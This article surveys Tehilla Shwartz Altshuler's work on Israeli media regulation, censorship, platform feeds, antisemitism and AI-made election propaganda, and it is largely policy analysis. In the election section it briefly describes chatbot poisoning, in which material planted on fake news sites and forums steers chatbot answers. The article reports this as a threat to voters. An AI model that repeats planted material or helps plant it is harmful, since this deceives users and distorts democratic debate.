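# Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler on AI, algorithms and democratic discourse in Israel

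## Her work on journalism and the Israeli setting

Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler is an Israeli scholar of law and technology who heads the Democracy in the Digital Age Program at the Israel Democracy Institute (IDI), an independent research center. She writes about the press, privacy, surveillance and artificial intelligence. She argues that recommendation algorithms (software that chooses and orders what each user sees), AI-generated content and the power of a few platforms damage public debate. She wants the law to govern how companies build these systems as well as what people post on the platforms.

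She came to these subjects through media regulation. According to Utopia Fest's *Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler*, she received her doctorate in law from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2004 and in 2011 headed research and development at the Second Authority for Television and Radio, which regulates Israel's commercial broadcasters. Her official biography, the Israel Democracy Institute's *Dr. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler*, lists postdoctoral studies at Harvard's Kennedy School, a team she led in 2018 and 2019 to draft a new privacy law, and her July 2023 Hebrew book on AI regulation, *Humans, Machines and the State*. She has written monthly for the business publication TheMarker Magazine since 2018, according to the conference organizer Cybertech Israel.

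Much of her work on journalism is practical. She wrote codes of ethics for the public broadcaster Kan and the business newspaper Globes. Since 2023 she has overseen the ethics tribunal of the Journalists' Association, and the Israel Democracy Institute's *Democracy in the Digital Age Program* lists her as a board member of the National Press Council. The association and the council have both gone to court over the government's media policy, so she has ties to one side of the litigation when she writes about that policy.

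### Broadcasters and their regulators

Besides Kan, Israel has three main commercial television channels, 12, 13 and 14. The council of the Second Authority regulates them, along with regional radio. The council sits outside the government to protect its independence, but the communications minister appoints its members with the government's approval (Israel Democracy Institute, *What Is the Significance of the Government’s Decision on the Second Authority*, 2026). A separate council regulates cable and satellite television.

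Israeli law has long limited the control that the owner of a commercial channel has over its news. The owner must set up a separate news company with its own license. The channel holds 60% of the voting shares in that company and the Second Authority holds 40%, and they divide the board seats in the same ratio. Hiring or dismissing the chief executive or the chief editor requires approval from 75% of the directors, so the owner cannot do either alone. A channel with annual revenue above 350 million shekels must also put at least 55 million a year into its news company.

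Smaller channels have lighter duties. Channel 14 has counted as one of them, but its audience has grown, and the Second Authority now has to decide whether it should keep that status. The Israel Democracy Institute's *חוק הפצת שידורים באמצעות תחנות שידור ספרתיות (תיקון מס' 8), התשפ"ה-2024* (2025) opposed a bill to extend the channel's regulatory benefits, including the right to charge cable and satellite companies for its signal, while larger channels must provide theirs free.

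### Her case for an independent press

Shwartz Altshuler's fullest statement on press regulation is the Israel Democracy Institute's *הצעת חוק התקשורת (שידורים), התשפ"ה-2025* (2025), an opinion she sent to the Knesset, Israel's parliament, in December 2025. She signed it with Elad Man, legal adviser to the civil-society group Hatzlacha. They begin with a point from the Communications Ministry's own economic analysis, that viewers often cannot tell reliable news from unreliable news, either before they watch it or long afterwards, and do not see the interests behind an editor's choices. Economists call this information asymmetry. In news, they argue, it harms both the individual viewer and a public that needs reliable information to debate and vote. Commercial channels also produce too little of the reporting that benefits society, because popular programs earn more.

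From this they argue that anyone who wants to regulate news through competition alone faces a dilemma. If the only danger is that a few companies dominate the market, general competition law can deal with it and news needs no statute of its own. If news does need its own statute, there must be some further reason, such as the quality of reporting or its independence from owners and politicians, and then competition rules cannot be enough. The argument is sound, but it shows only that competition leaves something out, not that a regulator would do better.

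She answers part of that doubt with professional ethics. She and Man would have each news organization write its own code around a few required principles and set up an internal committee to oversee it. The regulator would approve the code, check that the committee was working, and keep an ombudsman for public complaints. She does not want officials to judge individual reports, but she and Man argue that without some outside check a published code is only a declaration, because few viewers will spend months comparing broadcasts with its clauses.

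Shwartz Altshuler has defended independent news without defending every existing broadcaster. In 2016 the government considered undoing the reform that created Kan. She opposed the move in *חוות דעת בנושא הצעת חוק רשות השידור* (Shwartz Altshuler, 2016), but criticized the old Israel Broadcasting Authority as harshly as its enemies did. She described corruption, waste and improper pressure from inside and outside the authority, which had a budget of about a billion shekels a year. She concluded that the state had to close it and build a new body.

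### The military censor

Israel's press also works under a military censor, an office that dates from British rule. According to Index on Censorship, editors decide which items to submit before publication, and outlets may not reveal that the censor has cut anything. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Enough with the Censorship?* describes how courts, lawyers and editors softened the arrangement over the years. In 1966 the army's chief lawyer determined that the censor must use independent judgment and not take orders from outside. In 1989 the High Court limited bans to items nearly certain to do substantial harm to state security. Under an agreement with the editors, outlets can appeal to a committee of three, and the censor gives up the power to prosecute in return for their cooperation.

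Shwartz Altshuler wants to abolish the office of Israel's censor. She made the case in *Events in Jordan Prove the Power of Israel's Censor Has Grown*, an op-ed that Haaretz published after a shooting at the Israeli embassy in Jordan in July 2017. For more than 12 hours, the censor had barred any report that the incident had happened. She argues that the censor's power has grown in the internet age, although many people assume that access to foreign sites has made censorship futile. The censor now deals with every kind of platform, including social media, sometimes forbids Israeli outlets to quote foreign reports, and helps enforce court gag orders. She would give judges the power to block reports instead. Because she also calls some gag orders groundless, she wants the Press Council to send a representative to hearings on extending them.

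She cites Sima Vaknin-Gil, a former chief censor, as an ally. Vaknin-Gil does support her position, but somewhat less than the op-ed suggests. The Forward's *Israel's Military Censor Calls for New Openness* reported that Vaknin-Gil wanted to replace the censor with a streamlined civilian agency.

On March 3, 2026, during the war with Iran, a CNN anchor in Tel Aviv told viewers that she could see interceptors rising but would not show them live because of Israeli restrictions, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Israel’s Censor Unit Revs Up* (2026). The Algemeiner's *The Truth About Israel’s Wartime Censorship* (2026) defends such limits as ordinary wartime practice and points to similar rules in the Gulf states and Ukraine. It adds that millions of civilians with phones are much harder to restrain than a few news organizations. The comparison with Ukraine weakens Shwartz Altshuler's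 claim that the censor has no parallel in any democracy, at least during a war, but is less relevant to a permanent office with peacetime powers. The institute's *Enough with the Censorship?* takes a milder position than her op-ed, proposing that the censor lose its powers but remain as an adviser whom editors may consult. The institute was responding to reports that the prime minister's office had pressed the censor to block items about his private affairs.

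### The broadcasting law

Shlomo Karhi, the communications minister, has spent several years on a plan to replace this system of broadcasting regulation. He presents it as liberation from monopolies and officials. He told The Jerusalem Post's sister magazine that his model is the United States, "a free market in which the state does not intervene in content". Ynetnews reported that supporters expect more channels, a wider range of opinion and lower prices. The complaint about barriers to entry has merit. Shwartz Altshuler and Man concede that requiring a separate news company with a minimum budget is expensive for newcomers and fits poorly with websites that also produce video.

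Karhi inherited much of his plan from the previous government. In *חוות דעת בעניין הצעת חוק התקשורת (שידורים), התשפ"ג-2023*, Shwartz Altshuler and Man (2023) compared his first draft with one that government had published in 2022 and found that more than 75% of the text matched. They support a good deal of what he inherited, including a single regulator in place of two and rules that reach internet television. In 2025 they objected mainly that the bill abolished the separation between a channel's owner and its news company and put no other protection in its place. By their account, none of the public committees on television had proposed this change in 25 years.

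Shwartz Altshuler and Man also doubt that the market can support many more news channels, because Hebrew has a small audience and advertising money is moving to technology companies. State advertising figures that Hatzlacha obtained through a freedom of information request show that government spending with Google rose from about 37 million shekels in 2020 to 128 million in 2024. Over the same period, spending with Keshet, which runs Channel 12, fell from 37 million to 19 million. In 2024 Google received 3.5 times as much as Keshet, Reshet (which runs Channel 13), Kan and Channel 14 combined. The figures cover only one large advertiser, but its shift toward Google is clear. Shwartz Altshuler and Man expect new channels to fail, merge or survive as weak outlets that depend on whoever will pay for them. The ministry's economists had already argued that competition need not lower quality if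 the state adds incentives, transparency and light intervention. Shwartz Altshuler and Man answer that the bill contained hardly any of these. They also criticize the ministry for not modeling the effects on the Israeli market, though they had not done so either.

The bill's critics often went further than she did. In 2023 Kan and channels 12 and 13 warned of government censorship "as is customary in dictatorships", in a joint statement quoted in the Israel Democracy Institute's *What lies behind Karhi's radical broadcasting bill?* Shwartz Altshuler considered the later version less extreme. In a November 2025 interview with The Times of Israel, *Media bill won't give government direct editorial control, but risks putting press in the hands of biased owners*, she said the bill stopped well short of state control over news content. She feared a "race to the bottom", with less investigative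 work and more bias. She added that one could not separate the bill from a government that treats the media as an enemy.

The bill's details gave her some reason to worry about indirect pressure. It would replace licensing with registration, but a broadcaster could not operate unregistered, and the new council could suspend its registration before a hearing if it found "continuing harm to the public". The council could also fine broadcasters 1% of annual revenue. She and Man wanted a closed list of grounds for suspension and a lower starting point for fines. In place of the separate news company, they proposed a news committee of at least five directors inside any news provider with revenue of 20 million shekels or more. Shareholders would choose 60% of the members, and the rest would be split equally between independent directors and public representatives. The newsroom would have its own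 budget. Hiring or firing the editor would require 75% of the votes, including that of at least one outside director.

The Knesset passed the law on July 16, 2026, by 53 votes to 48. According to Globes' *Knesset passes broadcasting reform* (2026), it ends the separation between channels and news companies, removes the limits on cross-ownership and exempts foreign companies from having to invest in Israeli productions. Shwartz Altshuler and Man had argued against all three. The minister will appoint six of the new council's nine members on the advice of a search committee chaired by the director-general of his ministry. Shwartz Altshuler and Man had asked for a retired judge to chair the committee.

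The law has not taken effect. Globes' *Court freezes new broadcasting law; Karhi* (2026) reports that a High Court justice froze it three days after the vote and that Karhi said he would not cooperate. On October 29 the court gave the government until January 7, 2027 to explain why the law should not be canceled, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court demands answers on Israel's media law*. Nine justices will hear the 11 petitions, which concern both how the Knesset passed the law and what it contains.

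### The fight over the Second Authority

All of Shwartz Altshuler's safeguards need a regulator that ministers do not control, and in 2026 the existing one became the subject of a constitutional dispute. The council's term had expired at the end of 2025. In March the government approved a new council, and journalists' organizations, Channel 12 News and others petitioned against the appointments, citing political ties and conflicts of interest. The High Court kept the old council in place while it considered the case. Several of the old members then resigned, some to join the new council. On June 17 the justices said there was a "heavy suspicion" that the resignations were meant to defeat the court's earlier decisions, Ynetnews reported. They ordered the remaining members to carry on and calculated the quorum without those who had resigned.

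The government voted unanimously in early July not to recognize the council's decisions. It argued that the council had fallen below the minimum number of members set by statute, as i24NEWS's *Constitutional crisis?* explains. This is a serious point about the statute, and the court itself called the circumstances exceptional. The Israel Democracy Institute replied in its explainer that a government may ask the court to reconsider a ruling it thinks mistaken, but may not declare the ruling void. As an example, it said that if ministers refused to recognize a judicial decision by the chair of the Central Elections Committee, which runs national elections, the committee's staff would have to choose whom to obey. The consequences for broadcasters were more immediate, because the council had to rule on the sale of Channel 13, which was in financial trouble, and on the status of Channel 14.

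### Platforms outside the broadcasting rules

None of this regulation covers the platforms where many Israelis now get their news. Israel has no general law that regulates platforms or requires labels on AI-made content. Apart from the special rules on election propaganda, it has little law on political material online. Karhi's bill extended regulation to streaming services and news sites but left out social networks and the largest technology companies. Shwartz Altshuler and Man wanted criteria that would cover a dominant service such as YouTube where it directly replaces television.

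Shwartz Altshuler warned of disproportionate censorship and dysfunctional legal proceedings when the government promoted the "Facebook Bill", according to a summary in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Democracy and technology*. The bill would have let the government seek the removal of content from social networks.

Any rule for platforms also has to account for how they differ. Political campaigns run much of their organization on WhatsApp, where her program has warned that opponents can sabotage efforts to get out the vote and that spam filters can block legitimate accounts. Messages on WhatsApp and in Telegram channels spread mainly through groups, subscriptions and forwarding, while on X, Facebook, YouTube or TikTok a recommendation algorithm selects most of what users see. These algorithm-driven platforms measure engagement, meaning clicks, shares, comments and viewing time, and often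 design their feeds to increase it. An ethics code like the one she wrote for Kan doesn't suit such feeds because it binds editors, and they have none. For these services she favors design regulation, which governs how a platform works, including its feeds, alerts and default settings, rather than which posts it may carry.

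## Her argument about feeds, platform power and public debate

Shwartz Altshuler has argued for design regulation for about ten years, mostly in short essays and legal opinions. Together, these contain a five-step argument. She supports some steps with evidence and assumes others.

1. Platforms profit from attention. In *The Sins of the Digital Era*, an essay from 2021, Shwartz Altshuler writes that the business model of the technology giants allows lies and violence to flourish. She assumes this step, but few people dispute it, because advertisers pay for users' time.

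2. Companies build their products to hold that attention. The same essay describes apps that exploit users' weaknesses and lead them to hand over more private information. Her program adds endless scrolling, constant alerts and public popularity scores. She cites no research, but some outside evidence comes from the internal files that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked from Facebook. According to the Federmann Cyber Security Center's *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle*, they indicate that Facebook failed to address serious harms and possibly put its economic interests first.

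3. Feeds that reward engagement give hostile and false material more reach. In *Jews are the canary in the AI coalmine*, Shwartz Altshuler writes that such algorithms "prefer rage over truth and extremism over nuance". Most of the argument depends on this claim, and she largely assumes it. Her examples are the commentator Jackson Hinkle, who has millions of followers, and the musician Kanye West. Hinkle's followers chose to follow him, and West was famous long before his antisemitic statements, so neither case shows what a recommendation algorithm adds. Experiments that change people's feeds test the claim more directly.

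4. A few companies set the rules of public speech. She supports this step best. In *Elon Must*, which The Jerusalem Post published in May 2022, she points out that Twitter was about to pass to one man with "the sole power to make decisions".

5. The law should therefore regulate design and incentives. In *The Bondi Attack and the Cognitive Fog of Online Antisemitism*, she asks for rules that treat the design of platforms and AI systems as a matter of public interest. This conclusion needs a further premise, that better design would reduce the harm more than education, prosecution or the removal of posts would. She once put education first herself.

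### The Facebook Bill

Public Security Minister Gilad Erdan and Justice Minister Ayelet Shaked drafted the Facebook Bill in 2016 after a wave of attacks. It would have let administrative courts order platforms to remove posts at the request of state prosecutors. A representative of Shaked said the bill addressed only terrorism and Palestinian incitement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Facebook bill set to pass first reading*.

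The bill went much further, because it covered any criminal offense. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Facebook Bill Must Be Amended*, Shwartz Altshuler warned that it could apply to insults to a state employee or calls for a tax boycott. The state would not have to charge the author or even look for them. The court could hear only the state, without the evidence a criminal trial requires. In BloombergQuint's *Israel Set to Approve 'Facebook Law' Against Web Incitement*, she said she feared other countries would copy Israel.

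She objected strongly to the bill's procedure and scope, but she did not oppose every law against online incitement. In a position paper quoted in AFP's *Israel ministers approve bill to remove online 'incitement'* (2016), she called for a substantial revision that would give the state effective tools. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Israeli Facebook bill is Unenforceable*, she suggested that the state prosecute offenders after the fact and teach young children to use social media wisely. If ministers insisted on removal, she wanted it to follow the Terrorism Law's criteria and go through a criminal process in a district court.

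Her claim that the bill would not work is less convincing. She and Rachel Aridor-Hershkovitz, a colleague in her program, argued in the Israel Democracy Institute's *The "Facebook Bill" is a Step in the Right Direction* that users would share screenshots of a deleted post. They added that platforms already removed most of what the Israeli authorities asked them to. In 2017 the companies granted the great majority of the authorities' 12,355 requests. These figures suggest that Israel hardly needed the bill to get posts deleted, but they do not show that deletion reduced incitement. If screenshots would make court-ordered deletion ineffective, they would also make voluntary deletion ineffective.

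She and Aridor-Hershkovitz called this informal channel a "dialogue of censorship" and wanted clear criteria for it. The government told the Supreme Court that there would be "total anarchy" without it. Lawfare points out that a country that relies on such requests gives up making its rules through legislation and settling disputes in court. The bill would at least have involved a judge, but Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu halted it in July 2018, which left the less visible channel in place. His party said the bill was too broad and could lead to censorship, according to the St. Louis Jewish Light's *Netanyahu nixes controversial 'Facebook Law' allowing censorship of social media* (2018).

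In *Censorship democracy and the Facebook bill*, an op-ed from the same debate, Shwartz Altshuler already complained that algorithms skew the flow of information to suit large corporations, and she asked for more transparency about what makes posts go viral. But she traced much online abuse to the online disinhibition effect, people's tendency to type things they would never say to someone's face. She wrote that education could address this tendency but legislation could not. This explanation competes with her later one, because if disinhibition causes most of the abuse, people will be just as cruel in a WhatsApp group as in a feed. Redesigning the feed would then reduce how many people see abuse more than how much of it people write.

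### Private rules for public speech

By the 2020 US election she had moved toward legislation. In *Election Interference and Platform Responsibility*, she asked what democracies should do if the idea that true speech defeats false speech is "deeply flawed in a world of algorithms". She urged American politicians to reconsider Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Weakening that protection would change the companies' incentives, but not necessarily toward better design, because a company that can lose a lawsuit over a post has a reason to delete anything doubtful. She had opposed the Facebook Bill because it would lead to excessive removal.

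In January 2021 Facebook and Twitter banned Donald Trump. Yuval Shany, the institute's vice president, wrote its essay on the bans, *Online platforms are making up free speech rules as they go* (Shany, 2021). He called the platforms "de facto governments" that make, interpret and enforce law, and asked whether their standards were precise, whether they gave reasons and whether users could appeal. Shwartz Altshuler's own essay that year emphasized enforcement more. After months of vaccine rumors, and of street violence that rioters incited on TikTok, Facebook and WhatsApp, she wanted systems to find and remove dangerous content.

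In *Facebook is toxic in Hebrew too*, the Israel Democracy Institute called on lawmakers to protect privacy, outlaw predatory marketing and hold social media companies liable for harm in Israel. The Internet Society's Israeli chapter wrote in its letter *Call for Action* that anyone could test Meta's enforcement by searching Facebook for users named "fake name" in Hebrew, which would turn up widespread violations of the platform's rules.

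Shwartz Altshuler already worried about the owners of television channels, and in her essay on Musk she extended that worry to the owners of platforms. She wrote that rich people buy media for fame, for regulatory favors to their other businesses and for influence over public debate. Musk needed regulators to allow Tesla's self-driving cars onto the road. He had argued that national laws made community standards unnecessary. She replied that Twitter also operates in countries whose laws allow little free speech, and that states cannot enforce their laws against everything people post. She cited only the experience of the previous decade to support her claim that a network without rules would become toxic.

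In 2024 her program also questioned democratic theory. The Israel Democracy Institute's *What We Should Learn About Ourselves*, an essay for Facebook's 20th birthday, argues that social media has proved three assumptions false: that people are basically decent to one another, that a free marketplace of ideas leads to the truth, and that constant contact with voters makes politicians serve the common good. The last point is the most original. The program argues that politicians who must answer online crowds immediately cannot compromise and become steadily more extreme. The essay offers no study to support any of this argument. Even if its claims are correct, the assumptions may fail only under feeds that companies build for engagement, which would be a reason to change the feeds before revising democratic theory.

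In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checking program with notes by users, and would wait for users to report minor violations instead of searching for them automatically. Shwartz Altshuler said reports would take weeks, "an eternity in internet time", in Ynetnews' *Senior Holocaust Memorial historian says free speech on Facebook has its limits*. She attributed the change to Mark Zuckerberg's wish to align himself with the Trump administration. If so, the pursuit of attention is only part of the problem, because a government can influence a platform's rules without passing a law. Nadja Bar-Ner, a security analyst, welcomed the change in the same article, arguing that moderators had been biased against Israel and had hidden how much hatred there was.

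Her calls for stronger enforcement by platforms do not contradict her opposition to the Facebook Bill. A state that deletes a post without a trial uses public force against a speaker, while a company that applies its published standards withdraws a service, and the speaker can go elsewhere. But by her own account, a handful of companies control public debate, so the speaker has few alternatives. She also attacked the bill for dispensing with criminal procedure, yet a user whom Facebook bans gets no judge and no criminal standard of evidence. Her demand for transparency only partly resolves this tension.

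She has moved closer to her old opponents on voluntary cooperation by platforms. In 2016 Shaked wanted the law to require platforms to cooperate so that cooperation would not depend on "their whims", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ministers approve Facebook bill banning terrorist content*. In her Bondi essay, Shwartz Altshuler writes that vulnerable groups cannot rely on the companies' voluntary promises.

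### Antisemitism as a business

Shwartz Altshuler has applied her argument most fully to antisemitism. In 2024 the Israel Democracy Institute's *Digital Antisemitism* blamed "first and foremost" the platforms' weak enforcement of their own rules. A year later in her canary essay, she used the term "feature-based antisemitism" because she thinks platform design makes the spread of antisemitism inevitable. She names TikTok's For You page, YouTube's recommendations and the feeds of Facebook and Instagram.

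These services also recommend posts from accounts a user has never followed, which gives her a partial answer to the objection that users choose what they follow. But users still shape the recommendations by what they watch and share, so it is hard to separate the effect of the feed from users' own tastes.

The canary essay also describes uneven moderation. Platforms will remove a post that calls all Africans stupid, she writes, but keep one that says Jews control global finance, because its literal meaning attributes power to Jews. Fixing this requires better moderation rather than a new feed. Her three proposals in the essay don't deal with feeds either. She asks readers to be wary of companies that she says dictatorships control, such as TikTok and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and calls for global limits on the misuse of AI and stronger privacy laws.

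Later in 2025, Shwartz Altshuler wrote about how people profit from antisemitism. Her Forward article *Antisemitism is no longer just an ideology* describes a student whom Temple University suspended after an antisemitic incident at a bar. Days later he appeared on the podcast of Stew Peters, a Holocaust denier, who rewarded him with $100,000 in a cryptocurrency Peters had launched. Supporters also gave money through the crowdfunding site GiveSendGo. Shwartz Altshuler concludes that regulators should target the payments, technologies and financial platforms that make hatred profitable, because education alone is not enough.

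The case shows that hatred can attract money, but it is weak evidence about recommendation algorithms because the money came from a podcaster and willing donors. She does not discuss the risk that rules on payments would themselves pose to speech, since someone would have to decide which causes are hateful before cutting off their donations.

Her Bondi essay, written after the December 2025 shooting at a Hanukkah event at Sydney's Bondi Beach, comes closer to a full argument about design. She describes how a misleading headline becomes a viral clip, then a meme, then a message in private groups, until it looks like a consensus and nobody knows where it began. Grok, the AI assistant on X, misidentified the civilian who had disarmed an attacker and dismissed authentic footage as unrelated. She also writes that governments such as Iran and Qatar spread hostile narratives across platforms, but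 gives no evidence of their role after Bondi. If these governments do spread such narratives, changing the feed would address only part of the problem.

Outside figures support her point about the size of the audience. CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism online, reports in *Bondi Beach Terror Attack* (2026) that 164 antisemitic posts and comments about the attack drew more than 8.1 million views and 255,450 interactions. Its analysts collected the posts and comments, which were in English, French and Arabic, from five platforms between December 14 and 23. The view count does not show how much of the reach came from recommendations. To measure that, researchers would have to compare these posts with similar ones that were not antisemitic.

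Shwartz Altshuler wants platforms to disclose how they amplify information, how they target users and when a machine has made the content. She answers the free speech objection briefly, saying that these are basic conditions for a democratic society and do not unreasonably limit expression. That is a good answer for disclosure, which removes no posts, but a weaker one if a regulator tells a platform to stop amplifying antisemitism. The regulator must then define antisemitism, and hiding a post from everyone has much the same effect as deleting it. Some American legal scholars also regard a platform's choice of what to host and promote as constitutionally protected speech, though they are more open to transparency rules.

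### The Meta settlement

In 2026 a settlement between Meta and nearly every US state gave her program a more concrete model. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Meta Agreed to Protect America's Children. Who Will Protect Israel's?* sets out the terms. Meta will pay up to $18 billion and change Facebook and Instagram for American users under 18. These users will have a default limit of two hours a day, restricted access at night and restricted notifications during school hours. Meta will also check ages more strictly, hide like counts and offer a feed not personalized by an algorithm. The program considers the regulation of the product far more significant than the money.

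Most of these rules avoid the free speech problem. A daily limit applies equally to a dance video and a political speech, so no official has to judge either one. But it can still keep people from information they need. The program's essay begins with an Israeli child who reaches for Instagram after a missile siren to find out what happened, and a restriction on nighttime access could make that harder. The program does urge Meta to examine how its systems operate during wars. An Israeli version of the settlement would probably need an exception for emergencies.

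The program admits that the settlement has limits. Because Meta settled, no court decided whether an addictive design breaks the law. The terms don't address some risks to children, and about $5 billion of the payment depends on Meta's competitors making similar changes. The program sees that condition as a sign that Meta put its business first. The condition may also help children, who could otherwise move to an app that hasn't made the changes.

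As evidence of harm in Israel, the program cites a 2024 Justice Ministry report in which 63% of teenagers aged 12 to 17 said they had encountered difficult or harmful online content about the war. This figure measures exposure to content, but not how much of that exposure the feed caused and how much any child with a phone would have had during a war.

The settlement protects only Americans, and Israel is a small market with little power over a global company. The program wants the new Knesset to take up the matter, and suggests requiring platforms to assess risks to children, adopt safer defaults and prove that their protections work in Hebrew and Arabic. Another route is to sue, as Bank Leumi, a large Israeli bank, has done over fraudulent ads on Meta's platforms that impersonate it. The bank is seeking compensation and a court order to change Meta's systems. The program points out that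 children, unlike the bank, have no legal department. In an earlier essay, summarized in the Israel Democracy Institute's *AI & Tech*, the program proposed using the Western aid package to Israel to hold technology companies accountable. That would depend on the governments that pay for the aid.

Israel has a better chance if it asks for what Meta is already building. Once Meta has built hidden like counts and a non-personalized feed for American teenagers, it can extend them to Israel much more cheaply than it could design something for Israel alone. The state also seems to have some influence, since the companies granted most of its 2017 removal requests without a new law. Proof that the safeguards work in Hebrew would be harder to get, because Meta would have to do new work for relatively few users. Some legislators have become interested in ranking. Michal Woldiger and two other Knesset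 members drafted a 2026 bill on online responsibility that would protect minors and help the state enforce Israeli law on platforms. Its definitions cover systems that rank or recommend posts by engagement.

### Memory and medical decisions

Two recent essays from her program extend the concern from what people see to how they remember and decide. One warns that AI tools that can now turn an old photograph into a video and recreate a lost relative's voice could also rewrite memories of the Holocaust. The other begins with a patient whose doctors recommended surgery but who got a different view from ChatGPT. In its summary, the Israel Democracy Institute argues that AI "shapes the very environment in which our decisions are made".

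Neither case involves a feed. A chatbot answers one person in private, with no like count or crowd to provoke, so the argument about engagement applies only if the chatbot's maker also profits from keeping people in conversation. The concern about corporate power applies more directly, because a company's design choices can influence a patient's decision in ways the patient cannot see.

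## AI-made content in Israel's 2026 election: her warnings and the cases

Israel voted on October 27, 2026, in its first national election since AI tools for making realistic images, video and text became widely available. Shwartz Altshuler had spent much of the previous year warning about how campaigns and foreign governments would use them. In *Israel's first AI-era elections will put democracy to the test*, she defines election integrity as a level playing field where citizens form opinions and vote freely, based on reliable information and without deception. She thinks campaigns now try to influence whether people vote and whether they accept the result, as well as which party they choose.

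### Her warnings before the vote

She expected campaigns to hide coordination by varying their wording. In coordinated inauthentic behavior, accounts act together while posing as independent people. They are easiest to spot when they post the same text, but AI can write dozens of versions of one message. She said in December 2025 that social networks miss the connection between posts that differ slightly (Jewish Insider, *Experts raise red flags over AI's potential to disrupt Israel's next election*).

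AI can also fit a message to one person's fears, anger or hopes. She adds that machines can infer emotions from a picture of a face, which would let a campaign tailor its messages even more closely. Her essay gives no example of a campaign that has done this.

Chatbots worried her because Israelis already asked them for facts, opinions and emotional support, and she expected voters to ask them whether to vote and for whom. She also worried about chatbot poisoning, in which outsiders plant material online so that chatbots repeat it in their answers. She told Jewish Insider that people had already used fake news sites and Reddit forums to make chatbots give foreign users more pro-Israel answers. Campaigns could use the same methods on Israeli voters. She also warned that once anyone can fake a recording, a politician can dismiss a real one as AI, which is known as the liar's dividend.

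She gives four reasons why Israel would respond badly:

- Its election laws never defined interference for the digital age. The section on electoral corruption still lists curses, ostracism, boycotts and amulets.
- Decision-makers look at single posts and not at the whole information system.
- Platforms act so slowly that the election is over before they respond.
- Parties sometimes find it more convenient to benefit from deception than to fight it.

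Yuval Dror, a former dean of media studies at Israel's College of Management, told Jewish Insider that he doubted AI pictures and video would have a major impact. People can sometimes recognize an AI photo and usually recognize an AI video, he said, so the video tools would mostly save campaigns money on actors and ad agencies. He worried more about text, which is harder to detect and can make a few people look like a grassroots movement. Shwartz Altshuler disagrees with him about deepfakes but also worries about fake grassroots movements.

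### The image of Bennett and Lapid

In an early case, in January 2026, the leaders of four Arab parties signed a commitment to work toward running together and celebrated in front of cameras. Likud, Netanyahu's party, posted a picture of the celebration altered to include Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister challenging Netanyahu, and Yair Lapid, the opposition leader. Both appeared to hold hands with the Arab leaders, above the caption "the serving coalition", according to The Jerusalem Post. Bennett's party complained to the police a few days later and announced a petition to the Central Elections Committee.

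Shwartz Altshuler wrote in the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Fabricated Bennett/Lapid Image and the New Age of Election Propaganda* that the image reached WhatsApp and Telegram groups within minutes, before anyone knew it was fake. She called this kind of material "slopaganda", from "slop" and "propaganda", meaning political propaganda that campaigns mass-produce with AI.

Justice Noam Sohlberg, deputy president of the Supreme Court, chaired the committee. The first petition failed because the petitioners had not notified the other side, but Sohlberg granted the next one. He ordered Likud to remove the image from all its social media accounts and pay 8,500 shekels in costs, Israel National News reported.

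According to *Deepfake and Election Campaign Law*, a summary by the law firm S. Horowitz, he found no evidence that the picture was made with AI. The petitioners had offered no expert opinion, and ordinary editing software could have produced the picture. He still ruled against Likud under Section 13 of the election propaganda law, which forbids a party to campaign in a way that unfairly interferes with a rival's campaign. One of his reasons was that the picture looked authentic, and he said it might well not have deceived voters if Likud had clearly marked it as unreal. He wrote that free political speech does not include the "freedom to fabricate reality". But he refused to order a correction, because the petitioners had waited a week and a correction might revive the story. He left the question of mandatory labels to the Knesset.

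The ruling counts partly against Shwartz Altshuler, who had attributed the committee's inaction to a lack of up-to-date legislation, because a 1959 law was enough to get the image removed. The case supports her on speed, since the image spread in minutes and the order came much later, though the petitioners caused part of that delay. Likud did not have to tell people who had seen the image that it was false, and 8,500 shekels is unlikely to deter a national party.

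### A ban on AI images of rivals

Shwartz Altshuler proposed a broader rule, under which the committee would treat any AI-made depiction of a political rival in election propaganda as unfair interference under Section 13. She considers labels too weak, because a general notice that someone used AI does not tell viewers whether the people are fake or only the background. She also cites studies in which five platforms properly labeled fewer than a third of AI images and videos. She would not ban politicians from publishing fakes of themselves, though she calls the practice deeply problematic.

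Sohlberg objected to the January image because voters could take it for real. Under Shwartz Altshuler's ban, Likud would be at fault for using AI to show a rival, whether or not anyone believed the result. The ban might not have covered the January image, since nobody proved that AI had made it.

After Bennett and Lapid announced in April that they would run together, Likud posted a picture of this kind. It shows the two men as children sitting obediently in the back of a car while Mansour Abbas drives, according to the Forward's *Netanyahu deploys AI videos as political weapon*. Abbas leads Ra'am, the Arab party that joined Bennett's coalition in 2021. No voter would think the scene had happened. The picture expresses the opinion that Bennett and Lapid would depend on Abbas, and a cartoonist could draw the same thing by hand. A total ban would forbid it, but a rule against deception probably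 would not. Likud's caption, which called Bennett and Lapid's future partners "terrorism supporters", did more to smear them than the picture did, and neither rule would cover it.

The Jerusalem Post raised the satire objection in an editorial, arguing that the law should draw the line at deception and should not outlaw jokes or protect politicians from embarrassment. Shwartz Altshuler's essay does not discuss satire. Her point that people treat a picture as evidence could serve as a reply, but it applies to realistic images and hardly to the one in the car. Arik Rudnitzky, a researcher at her institute, comes closer to a reply when he tells The Forward that AI imagery "goes straight to the back of your mind". The Central Elections Committee similarly told Kennedy (2026), in *Inside the world's first 'AI election'*, that even labeled fakes can leave a lasting impression. That may be true,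 but a good cartoon also leaves a lasting impression, so this argument would justify banning much more than AI.

A rule against deception also has a gap. Another Likud video showed Netanyahu's rival Gadi Eisenkot turning away from a figure in an "Israeli unity" shirt and embracing Abbas. Critics said the figure resembled Eisenkot's son Gal, who died in Gaza in December 2023. Likud denied intending the resemblance and replaced the figure with a woman. The video would have been just as hurtful if every viewer had known it was artificial, and Shwartz Altshuler's ban would have covered it. Still, a rule against deception fits Section 13 better, because it is hard to see how a picture that fools nobody interferes with a rival's campaign.

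### Voter data and WhatsApp

Israeli parties use apps that combine the electoral register with personal information, and they wanted their representatives at polling stations to report who had voted. Sohlberg ruled that the law did not authorize the representatives to take this information out of the polling stations, and that doing so would violate voters' privacy. Likud went to the High Court. In September 2026 Shwartz Altshuler, with help from Nir Yasur, wrote an opinion for the committee members who had to decide whether to accept Sohlberg's ruling. She supported the ruling and added another reason for it.

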